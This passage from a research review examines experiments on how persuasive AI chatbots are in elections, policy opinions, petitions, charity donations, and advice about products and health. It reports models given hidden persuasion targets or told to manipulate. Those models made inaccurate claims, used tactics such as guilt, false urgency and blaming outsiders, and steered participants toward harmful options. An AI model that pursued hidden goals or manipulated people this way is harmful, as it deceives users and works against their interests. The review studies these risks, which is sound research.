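
A real voter who has followed a candidate for years has probably heard much of what the chatbot has to say, and may have a reply ready for the rest. She may also be loyal to a party, but Rand says in the Vanguard report that the results go against the idea that partisans simply ignore facts that conflict with their loyalties. A shift of four points rarely changes the vote of someone who strongly prefers one candidate.

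The comparison between countries somewhat supports this explanation. Carney had entered politics only months before the Canadian vote, and Nawrocki, a historian, was fighting his first national campaign. Poilievre was much better known than Carney, yet the chatbot arguing for him did at least as well as the one arguing for Carney. The explanation could still hold, since voters were choosing between two people and could have learned something new about either. But Lin and colleagues did not randomly assign people to famous or obscure candidates. The American experiment also took place in a different year and political climate, so fame may explain only part of the gap.

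### Many claims, delivered fast

In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI began replying to a participant's objection in under a second and wrote 294 words on average. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Over a conversation of about six turns, the AI made around 37 claims specific enough to check, while the debaters made about three. Coaching later added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' total, a reported rise of 54%.

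Thirty-seven claims might persuade better than three for several reasons. Each claim might add a little. Or most might do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. Someone who opposes a sugar tax because it takes money from poor families may ignore ten figures about diabetes, then change her mind on learning how the government would spend the revenue. People may also take a long list of facts as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the facts themselves. This last possibility is the most worrying for anyone concerned about manipulation, because it relies on a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between the three explanations with their data.

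*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger experiment by a team that included some of the same researchers, provides evidence that the number of claims matters. It collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. It covered 19 AI models and more than 700 political issues, according to *How do AI models persuade?* by the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part. The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to concentrate on facts and evidence, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to show that other people agreed. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, according to Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* (2025). Tailoring the argument to the individual had only a small effect.

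For each instruction, the researchers compared the average number of claims with the average opinion after the conversation. A computer had assigned the instructions at random, so the groups that received more claims were otherwise similar to the rest. This makes the comparison much stronger than checking whether conversations with more claims were more persuasive, since a curious participant might both ask for more facts and be easier to persuade. It still doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of claims, because an instruction to use facts may also make a chatbot sound more confident or polite.

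Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots not to use any. In Canada, this cut the rise in stated votes for Poilievre from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. It made no clear difference to stated votes for Carney or for either candidate in Poland, though estimates for separate groups of voters are imprecise.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of speed and volume most directly in their second experiment, where they held the AI to the pace of a debater, with replies of about 50 words that arrived after about a minute and a half. The restricted AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6 pp). People stayed in the conversation for just as many turns, so the AI did not lose its advantage because they left early. Their ratings of how strong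 the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them.

The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

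But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Even at human speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made between four and five. If only the count mattered, the AI would have stayed ahead. The debaters may have chosen their claims better or made better use of each one. The experiment's rules also held them back a little by not letting them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of good answers might close some of the gap.

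UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an independent study. GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders and made more arguments. But it also gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, agreed with people more often, and exchanged more pleasantries, while the humans were better at asking questions. Any of these differences could have affected the result, and only an experiment that changes one at a time could show how much each contributed.

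### Why opponents argue back less

Persuasion is also easier when the other person does not resist. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments he and a co-author ran on everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Participants gave their view, then discussed it with a partner who argued for the opposite. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies.

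This design is useful here because everyone started out opposed to the chatbot's position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the chatbot persuaded them more. Tomaino's explanation is that they saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that it had no real opinions or that somebody had fixed its position in advance. We often try to win over a friend who disagrees with us, and in doing so we rehearse our own reasons. People seem to do this less with a machine.

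A study by Tormala and Lu, described by Stanford University, points the same way but gives a different reason. People were more receptive to an opposing message when they believed an AI had written it, and they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Someone could think a chatbot is both neutral and impossible to argue with. But telling people that a campaign has programmed the chatbot should make it seem less neutral without making it seem more open to persuasion.

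Low stakes may also have made it easier to give way, since few people mind much about losing an argument over when to exercise. People may defend their choice of president harder. Tomaino and his co-author randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued back, so the link between arguing less and changing one's mind is less certain than the effect of the label.

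Their finding also makes the test of speed and volume harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, but a 300-word reply that appears within a second is a strong clue. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like. It may have become less persuasive partly because people started arguing with it as they would with a person, and not only because it made fewer claims. Speed could also discourage arguing simply because people have little chance to answer everything in 300 new words each turn. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the speed of the replies while telling everyone truthfully that they come from an AI.

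### When the claims are false

Stafford argues that the experiments are good news for human rationality, because the chatbots succeeded by giving evidence and reasons, as a good human advocate would, and psychological tricks worked less well. On this view, the 48% of opponents who changed sides were mostly learning something, like the woman who gave to a charity after checking its accounts, and perhaps nobody should worry that AI persuades so many people.

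The argument is good if what they learned was true. But in the *Levers* experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. A chatbot that has used its best evidence and keeps making claims may start to include weaker or invented ones. Stafford acknowledges this trade-off but points out that telling a model to persuade people regardless of the truth did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a side effect of the effort to persuade rather than the reason it works.

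Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about equally strongly, and that people who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much. Participants' ratings of whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots in the election experiments were as persuasive when their claims were false as when they were true.

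In those experiments, most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Rand thinks the models reproduced a pattern in the online text they were trained on. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia that this happened even though the chatbots were instructed to be truthful. False claims can therefore change voters' minds even when nobody intends to deceive them.

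Stafford expects people to stop trusting AI if it keeps misleading them. That might happen over years, with a free press to expose the errors. But people can only lose trust over falsehoods they discover, and participants in these experiments rarely noticed them during the conversation. Stafford also points out that a voter in an election campaign will hear from the other side. Hearing both sides is a fairer test of reason than talking to a single one-sided chatbot. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by the better argument only works if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

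Some of the opponents who changed sides were therefore probably right to do so, while others acted on something false, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as a possible means of manipulation. The split probably depends on the model, because in the Hackenburg experiments some AI models were more accurate than the humans they competed with and others were far less accurate. Outsiders can't work out the split by reading the conversations, because Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 of them. AISI does not allow them to share the rest, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

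## Actions: petitions, donations and the difference between converting and mobilising

The opponents who changed sides in the policy experiments only had to give a different answer on a scale. In two large experiments, chatbots also got people to act by signing real petitions. But the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, so these experiments provide much less evidence about people who did not want to sign.

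### Collecting signatures

A team including several researchers from the debater experiments ran the first petition experiment in September 2025 with 8,000 British adults and the second in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people. A computer assigned each participant to one of eight petitions by real campaign groups, including calls to end the suffering of mother pigs, to let people seeking asylum work, and to make the seats in Parliament match how people vote.

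Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor from 1 to 7. About four in five then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim, and the rest had a neutral chat.

Afterwards, everyone could sign through a pop-up window. The researchers did not store the names and email addresses entered, so they probably can't tell how many were false.

The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Because the samples were large, the 95% interval extends less than three points either side of each figure. The second result means about one extra signature for every five people who talked to a persuasive chatbot instead of having a neutral chat.

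It's hard to say why the second effect was larger, because the researchers made three changes without testing them separately. They replaced some of the AI models with newer ones, swapped two of the petitions and wrote instructions designed to prompt action.

The first experiment also offered people two more demanding ways to help. They could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation, or earn money for it by clicking repeatedly, at 3p a click up to £3. The chatbots had smaller effects on both than on signing the petition, though the effects aren't strictly comparable, because signing is measured as a share of people and a donation as a share of a bonus. The difference makes sense, since a donation costs money and a hundred clicks take some patience, while signing has little downside beyond a few unwanted emails. The chatbots were also trying to get signatures, so any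 donations or clicks were a side effect.

### Who the extra signers were

Mobilisation means getting people to act on a view they already hold. Conversion means getting someone to support a position they opposed, or to agree to something they had refused. A campaign needs both, but conversion matters more to anyone worried about what AI can do to unwilling people.

In the first experiment, the researchers separated prior supporters, who had rated their support for the petition above 5, from the other participants. In the second, they used the whole support scale instead of a cut-off. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who were not prior supporters but increased signing mainly among prior supporters, so most of the effect on signing looks like mobilisation.

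An average can easily hide this. Suppose a chatbot raises signing by 28 pp among the 60% of participants who are supporters and by 7 pp among the other 40%. The overall effect is 19.6 pp, almost the same as in the second experiment, although neither group responded by that amount. Applying the average to the less supportive group would overestimate the chatbot's effect on them almost threefold.

Even the 7 pp figure would be weak evidence about opponents, because "everyone else" includes people who rated their support at 4, which is neutral, or 5, which is above the midpoint. The invented figures below give the same two averages even though the chatbot has no effect on people who oppose the petition.

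| Support before the chat (invented figures) | Share of participants | Effect on signing | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters (6 or 7) | 60% | +28 pp | 16.8 pp |
| Mildly favourable (5) | 20% | +12 pp | 2.4 pp |
| Neutral (4) | 10% | +4 pp | 0.4 pp |
| Opposed (1 to 3) | 10% | 0 pp | 0 pp |
| Everyone | 100% | | 19.6 pp |

The chatbot might equally have raised signing by 7 percentage points at every level from 1 to 5, in which case it would have led some real opponents to sign. The split into two groups doesn't show which of these happened.

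The researchers have published their data, so anyone could look separately at the people who started at 1, 2 or 3. There may not be many of them, since few people object to protecting trees or to better care for disabled children. If 10% of the second sample were opponents, there would be about 800 in the chatbot groups and 200 in the control group. If 5% of those 200 signed, the interval around the chatbot's effect would extend about 3.5 pp either side, so a chatbot that persuaded two in every hundred opponents to sign would be hard to distinguish from one that persuaded none. Combining the two experiments would help a little.

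People can support a petition's cause and still be unwilling to sign it. A man might agree with every word of a petition against facial recognition but never give his email address to campaign groups. If a chatbot talks him into signing, he looks like a mobilised supporter because his opinion hasn't changed. But he would have refused if asked before the chat, so the chatbot has persuaded an unwilling person. The experiments can't distinguish him from a supporter who had never heard of the petition and was happy to sign it, because nobody asked either of them to sign beforehand. Most of the extra signers were probably more like the second person, since few participants are likely to have come across the petition before, let alone decided against signing it.

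### Why opinions and actions come apart

The chatbots changed one group's opinions and another group's actions. Even a chatbot that influences everyone equally could produce this pattern.

Suppose everyone has a willingness to sign between 0 and 100, and signs if it is above 80. A chatbot adds 15 points to everyone's score. Anyone who started between 65 and 80 now signs, while a woman who started at 20 ends at 35 and does not. If the researchers instead measure opinions on a scale with a maximum of 7, her change shows up clearly, but a supporter who started at 7 shows no change, even if the conversation is what got him to sign.

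The petition results therefore don't prove that the chatbots had no influence on opponents, who may have become a little less hostile without coming anywhere near signing. That is still somewhat reassuring for someone worried about unwanted actions, at least for a single conversation.

The researchers also checked whether the kinds of chatbot that changed opinions most collected the most extra signatures. They compared average effects across groups of participants whose chatbots had different instructions. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, so they found no evidence that the two effects go together.

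That is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because the second experiment tested only eight strategies. With one data point per strategy, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link in either direction is possible. Splitting each strategy by the four AI models in the experiment would give 32 points and narrow the interval to about −0.2 to 0.5, but each point would then rest on only about 250 people.

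Chance errors in the individual points also tend to pull a correlation towards zero. Suppose chance accounts for half of the variation between strategies, both in their measured effects on opinion and in their measured effects on signing. The expected correlation would then be only about 0.5, even if the true effects matched perfectly. The true differences between strategies seem to have been small as well, which makes them hard to distinguish from chance.

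A correlation across conditions doesn't describe individuals. People who changed their minds may well have been more likely to sign than people who didn't, even if the strategies that changed the most minds didn't produce the most signatures.

The results for factual information are better evidence of a gap between opinions and actions. In both experiments, giving people information helped to change their opinions, as it had in earlier research, but the researchers found no sign that it drove their actions. Making many factual claims, which worked so well on policy opinions, may therefore be a poor way to get people to sign a petition.

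We therefore shouldn't use the 48% of opponents who changed sides on British policies to estimate how many would sign a petition for something they had opposed, or give money to it. A company that tests its models only on opinions could also miss one that is unremarkable at argument but very good at getting people to act.

### Eight ways to ask

The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to sign, with about 1,000 people assigned to each.

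| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions |
| If-then planning | Help the person decide when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
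| Facts about the issue | Give evidence that the problem is serious and urgent |
| Facts about impact | Show what one person's action can achieve |
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven, or use none of them |

All eight strategies increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. The chatbots that gave facts about the issue had the smallest effect. If the strategies had all been equally effective, chance would typically have spread the eight estimates over about four points, and only rarely over more than seven. Part of the 7.5-point gap between the best and the worst is therefore probably real, but the order of the other six is weak evidence of which worked better.

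Commitment escalation works by a series of small agreements. A chatbot campaigning for pigs might first ask whether animals should suffer needlessly, and almost everyone says no. It then asks whether farms should have to give sows more room, whether the person would support a campaign for this, and finally whether they will sign. Each agreement makes refusing the next request feel a little more inconsistent. In the related foot-in-the-door technique, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser made famous in 1966, a small request prepares the way for a larger one. Door-in-the-face reverses the order and starts with the larger request.

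This strategy may be especially relevant to unwilling people because they don't have to support the petition at the start. The chatbot only needs to find a value they share and lead them from there to the request. This is ordinary argument if each step follows from the last. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, it becomes manipulation when the chatbot exploits the person's wish to appear consistent, making it harder for them to judge the final request on its merits. An honest persuader would accept "I care about pigs, but I don't want to sign" as a reasonable answer.

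If-then planning is a tool for mobilising, best suited to people who intend to act but might not get round to it. The person forms a specific plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, such as "when the petition opens, I will fill in my name straight away". But in the experiment, the petition appeared soon after the chat, which left little time to forget. The plan may have worked partly as a promise to the chatbot, much like the last step of commitment escalation.

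The results may also be similar because the chatbots' conversations differed less than their instructions did. All of the chatbots had the same goal and asked people to sign. A direct request from a polite and attentive partner may account for much of the effect, whatever the strategy. To test this, researchers would need another group whose chatbot simply mentioned the petition and asked for a signature.

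Differences between strategies look small among human fundraisers as well. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label the strategies in 1,017 typed conversations in which one online worker tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. The type of strategy was a weak predictor of who donated. Wang and colleagues, who collected the conversations, had earlier tested ten strategies on 252 of them and found that only providing information about the donation had a statistically significant link to giving. They did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the strategies had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

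Guilt was an exception in the larger analysis: attempts to make people feel guilty were associated with less giving. Guilt may put people off, or persuaders may turn to it only after the other person has started to resist, in which case the resistance would explain both the guilt and the lower giving. The analysis can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned the strategies at random. An experimenter could test this by waiting until someone refuses and then randomly deciding whether the persuader uses guilt.

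### Raising money for Save the Children

The petition chatbots had only small effects on donations, but they were not mainly asking for money. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a direct appeal for money in their Save the Children experiment.

The human competitors were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. This was the "facts about impact" strategy from the petition research. Hackenburg and colleagues chose it over the factual approach from their opinion experiments because it had done well at prompting action.

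| Comparison | Difference in average donation from a £1 bonus | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against a neutral chat | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers against a neutral chat | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The AI therefore raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers. The ratio is less certain than the gap in pence, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from under 2p to nearly 12p.

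Participants also rated how far their partner had used each of seven strategies, which matched those in the petition experiment except for the combined one. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every strategy, including those its instructions did not mention. The gap was largest for if-then planning (15.0 points), followed by commitment escalation (12.6) and impact (10.3), the strategy the AI was supposed to use. The AI may also have used other methods, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who feel convinced may give high ratings to everything, so the ratings are a poor guide to what the AI wrote.

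As in the opinion experiments, the canvassers may have done worse because they had to type instead of working face to face, as they usually do. In person, they can see hesitation, smile or show a photograph, and many people find it harder to refuse someone in front of them than someone in a chat window. So the AI would not necessarily raise more money than the same canvassers working in person.

The AI's success doesn't seem to depend entirely on conversation. In two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), fixed donation appeals written by language models raised more than appeals written by humans, even humans with academic training in the behavioural sciences. The AI's texts used more emotional and moral language and more elaborate wording. Polished writing may make a charity seem more trustworthy or professional, which would help persuade undecided strangers. But a fixed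 appeal can't respond to a refusal, so these results are little help in judging what happens after someone says no.

### Whether any of the donors had been unwilling

Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their estimates using participants' earlier ratings of their willingness to donate. The adjustment removes differences in donations that come from how generous people already felt, which makes the AI's effect easier to detect. The result is still an average over everyone, from people eager to give to people who would rather keep the money, so it doesn't measure the effect on people with low ratings.

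Average donations can rise a lot without a single new donor. Suppose that after a neutral chat, 60% of people give 50p each and 40% keep their whole bonus, so the average gift is 30p. If an AI persuades those same donors to give about 85p each and has no effect on the rest, the average rises to about 51p. That increase would match the 21.3p effect.

The AI's 14.7p lead over the canvassers in average donation came from larger gifts as well as additional donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI (interval 2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p larger. Since nobody could give more than £1, six extra donors in every hundred people can add at most 6p to the average donation. So at least 8.7p of the lead, or about three fifths, came from larger gifts.

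Those six additional donors per hundred are the nearest thing in these experiments to evidence that an AI won over people who would have given nothing. They would have kept their whole bonus after talking to a professional fundraiser, and the AI got something out of them. (A few might have given after a neutral chat and been put off by the canvassers, but the canvassers raised donations on average, so this was probably not common.)

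Still, none of them had turned down a request before the conversation began. Some may have been reluctant to give any money, while others may have had no plans to donate but were happy to once they had a good reason. The follow-up doesn't show which kind was more common. By then the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable, and its lead over the canvassers was only 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p). That could equally be because the effect of a pleasant conversation wore off or because people had given reluctantly and did not want to give again.

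## Choices that can cost the person money or health

People lose almost nothing by signing a petition, and those who gave 50p to Save the Children had at least helped a charity. Manipulation is a bigger worry when the person who gives in ends up worse off. In several experiments that come closer to that situation, an AI argued for risky investments, unsuitable products, wrong quiz answers or sponsored books. None recorded an explicit refusal, and the losses were small or imaginary, but some recorded what people preferred before the AI argued for something else.

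### Funds, supplements and policies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read the one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to the model for at least five turns. The model always had the hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. In half the conversations, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they didn't mention tactics and instructed it not to deceive people or invent information.

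In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a steady fund of large companies and a risky technology fund. In the health task, they compared two supplements, one stronger and one safer. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning, while the other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. In the policy task, they rated their support for a national policy.

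The belief flip is the most useful measure of persuasion in unwilling people, because it covers only the roughly 4,500 participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards. For example, a participant might have put 70% of the money in the risky fund, heard the case for the steady fund, and finished with 60% in the steady fund.

| Task | Flipped after cards | Flipped after model with a goal only | Odds ratio against cards | Flipped after model told to manipulate | Odds ratio against cards |
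|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% (153 of 435) | 62% (314 of 504) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 65% (327 of 502) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Policy | 31% (174 of 553) | 46% (232 of 508) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 49% (263 of about 535) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Health | 46% (234 of 505) | 41% (197 of 484) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55% (271 of 492) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

The model told to manipulate flipped about 30 more opponents per hundred than the cards did in finance, 18 more in policy and 9 more in health. The 95% interval for each figure is about six points either side. Without the instruction to manipulate, the model did slightly worse than the cards in health, though that difference could be due to chance.

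After talking to the model told to manipulate, 55% of opponents flipped in health and 49% in policy, so health's last place doesn't mean that people are hardest to persuade about their health. Health comes last because the cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive there. The counting rule may also have helped the health cards a little, since someone who ended at exactly 50 counted as flipped in the health task but not in the policy task. The model also seems to have been less persuasive on health. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other tasks, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

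The finance result needs similar care because nobody could have had a long-standing preference between two invented funds. These opponents had probably formed their view a few minutes earlier from a short description. Someone with such a new view has little reason to defend it and still has a lot to learn, and a conversation can explain what a bad year in a technology fund means better than a card can. Neither fund was the wrong choice, so a person who moved from the risky fund to the steady one may have been persuaded against her first view and still have made a sensible decision.

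### Acting on the final view

After the conversation in the policy task, Akbulut and colleagues let participants sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. The petition always matched the view the participant held at the end, so someone who still opposed the policy got a petition against it. Signing therefore shows how ready people were to act on their view, but doesn't test whether the model could get people to sign something they disagreed with.

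The same applies to the tasks involving money. The donation went to a group that shared the participant's final view. In the health task, participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they had chosen. In the finance task, they could keep an extra £1 or stake some of it on their own final strategy, believing that the stake might double or halve.

People were more likely to stake money on their strategy after talking to the model (62% when it had been told to manipulate and 60% when it had only a goal) than after the cards (52%). These figures include people who had agreed with the model from the start and people who had resisted it and were backing their original choice, so the model may have made everybody more confident about investing. In the other two tasks, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. About 15% donated after talking to either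 version of the model and 12% after the cards, and about one in ten people in every group paid for the supplement trial.

As with the petitions in the previous section, the differences between countries in opinions did not match the differences in actions. Participants in India strengthened their existing views less often than those in the UK and US in the policy and health tasks, yet were more likely to sign, donate or pay. Testing a model only on American opinions would have been a poor guide to what Indian users might do.

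### Manipulative tactics and whether they worked

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's propensity to manipulate by having a second language model check every reply in the policy task for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and blaming a group of outsiders. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave the tested model only a goal.

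The second figure matters because many companies could give a chatbot a sales target without asking it to manipulate anyone. The exact rates are less certain than they look, because the language model that did the labelling was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. People also disagree about the difficult cases.

The model told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the one given only a goal, but it was only slightly more successful in the policy task, where it flipped 49% of opponents, compared with 46%. The interval around that 3-point difference runs from about −3 to 9 points, so the manipulative instructions may have helped somewhat or not at all. In finance, the two versions flipped people at about the same rate. Even the model told to manipulate used no detectable cue in about 70% of its replies,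 so ordinary arguments may have accounted for most of the flips with both versions.

In the health task, though, the instruction clearly mattered, since 55% flipped with it and 41% without it. Akbulut and colleagues didn't count cues in that task, so we don't know whether the model used more of them there. The model was also told not to deceive only when it was given a goal alone, so the extra flips might have come from false claims about the supplements rather than from guilt or fear.

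Akbulut and colleagues also found that people tended to change their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish that appeals to guilt backfire or that blaming outsiders persuades people.

But nobody randomly assigned the individual cues. As with the human fundraisers who used guilt, a model may turn to fear because the person is already resisting. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 100 are stubborn and 100 are easier to persuade. Whatever the model writes, 20% of the stubborn people and 60% of the others will change sides. The model appeals to fear with 60 of the stubborn people and only 20 of the others. Of the 80 people who receive the appeal, 24 change sides, or 30%. Of the 120 who don't, 56 change sides, or 47%. Fear therefore appears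 to reduce persuasion even though it had no effect on anyone.

The topic can mislead in the same way. One of the Indian policies would have replaced farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers, and the cards in its favour mentioned middlemen who illegally divert cheap fertiliser. A model arguing for that policy has an obvious group to blame. If people also found that policy easy to support, blame would correlate with persuasion even if the blame had no effect. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests, so some could also be due to chance.

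### Advice that serves somebody else

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, unlike in the finance task, some options were worse for the person who chose them, at least within the story. Each participant took on the problems of an imaginary user. In the financial half, the user wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a place to buy clothes online. One option suited the user's needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an expensive one with features the user didn't need, and one whose low price hid a costly subscription. In the emotional half, the user had low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work, and the bad options were to withdraw, vent or take all the blame.

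Participants rated the four options, chatted for at least ten turns with an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and rated the options again. A neutral assistant tried to help the participant. A manipulative one had a harmful option as its hidden target and scored 100 points if the participant chose it, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third assistant had the same aims plus a list of psychological tactics.

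| Share of decisions that switched to a harmful option | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial (116 people) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional (117 people) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim therefore raised harmful switches by about 33 percentage points in the financial choices and 30 in the emotional ones. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the financial choices, a gap of about 27 points.) The list of tactics did not increase the number of switches, much as the instruction to manipulate added little in Akbulut and colleagues' finance and policy tasks.

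Each group had only about 40 people, each making three decisions. If those decisions were independent, the interval around the 33 points would run from about 21 to 45. But a person who trusts the assistant about fitness trackers may also trust it about clothes. In the worst case, if each person's three decisions always went the same way, the interval would run from about 12 to 54. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

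The neutral assistant steered people towards the best option, so the gap between the groups combines the harm the manipulative assistants did with the bad choices the neutral one prevented. It is hard to separate the two without a group that rated the options twice and got no advice.

Many of the people who switched had not started with the best option. With the neutral assistant, 31.7% of financial decisions moved to the best option and 23.3% stayed with a harmful one, so at least 55% began with a harmful option and at most 45% with the best. Random assignment should have made the other groups similar. With the assistant that had only a hidden aim, 9.6% of decisions stayed with the best option, so at most about 35% could have moved away from it. The rest of the 61.4% that switched apparently moved from one harmful option to another. Everyone who switched ended up with something other than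 their first preference, but perhaps only half gave up a good choice for a bad one.

Few participants noticed the influence. In comments on the financial tasks, 13% of those who had talked to the assistant with a hidden aim mentioned signs of it, as did 29% of those whose assistant had also been given the tactics. Most called the assistants helpful. But participants were judging products for an imaginary user with imaginary money, so they had little reason to be suspicious. Someone spending her own savings might have asked why a good fitness tracker was available only by pre-order and had almost no reviews.

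### Losing a bonus by agreeing

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with real money at stake. The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and others to act as persuaders. Some quiz-takers worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz-takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 on top of their £5 fee.

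The AI persuaded quiz-takers more often than the human persuaders did, whether it was arguing for right answers or wrong ones. Compared with people who worked alone, quiz-takers were less accurate and earned less when the AI argued for wrong answers, and were more accurate and earned more when it argued for right ones.

People taking a quiz for money want to answer correctly, so this is good evidence that an AI can lead people to choices against their own interests. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI can overcome their resistance, because the quiz-takers answered only after the chat. We can't tell who would have answered correctly without it and who had no idea. One question asked which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh", a people the researchers had made up. Someone who has never heard of either has good reason to listen to a chat partner who sounds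 sure.

A wrong answer also cost quiz-takers money indirectly, because only the best performers won the bonus. Someone who was already doing badly lost nothing by getting another question wrong.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) does record the target's first choice. In its game, a target picks one of three policy proposals, such as ways of regulating AI, and a persuader then tries to move them to a different one. In one experiment, with 152 participants, the researchers assigned each target values, such as caring about safety and disliking fast development. Targets earned $1 for each game in which they chose the proposal that best fitted those values. In another experiment, with 79 participants, targets used their own values. The persuader was either a human or o3, an OpenAI model, and in some games could see what the target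 valued and knew.

| Targets who switched to the persuader's proposal | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, hidden from the persuader | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 games |
| Assigned values, shown to the persuader | 66% of 35 games | 35% of 62 games |
| Own values, hidden | 43% of 23 games | 37% of 57 games |
| Own values, shown | 94% of 18 games | 54% of 48 games |

These rates count every target who switched from a different first choice, including any who might have switched after a neutral chat, because no comparison group had one. The AI clearly beat the humans only when it could see the target's values, and the 94% comes from just 18 games. The researchers also discarded about half of the completed games with assigned values, and 61% of those with the targets' own values, because the target's first choice didn't fit those values. That leaves the more careful players,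 who may be harder to persuade than most people.

These targets were not paid to hold out. Their bonus depended on finding the best proposal, whether or not it was their first choice. They began with only part of the information, and the persuader's proposal was sometimes better for them than the one they had started with. Moore and colleagues compared the targets with a perfectly rational computer player that had the same information, and found that people almost never made a worse choice than it did. They also point out that when two proposals looked equally good, the computer player always kept its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader because they had nothing to lose. Agreeing in that case is politeness and does not show that the persuader overcame their resistance.

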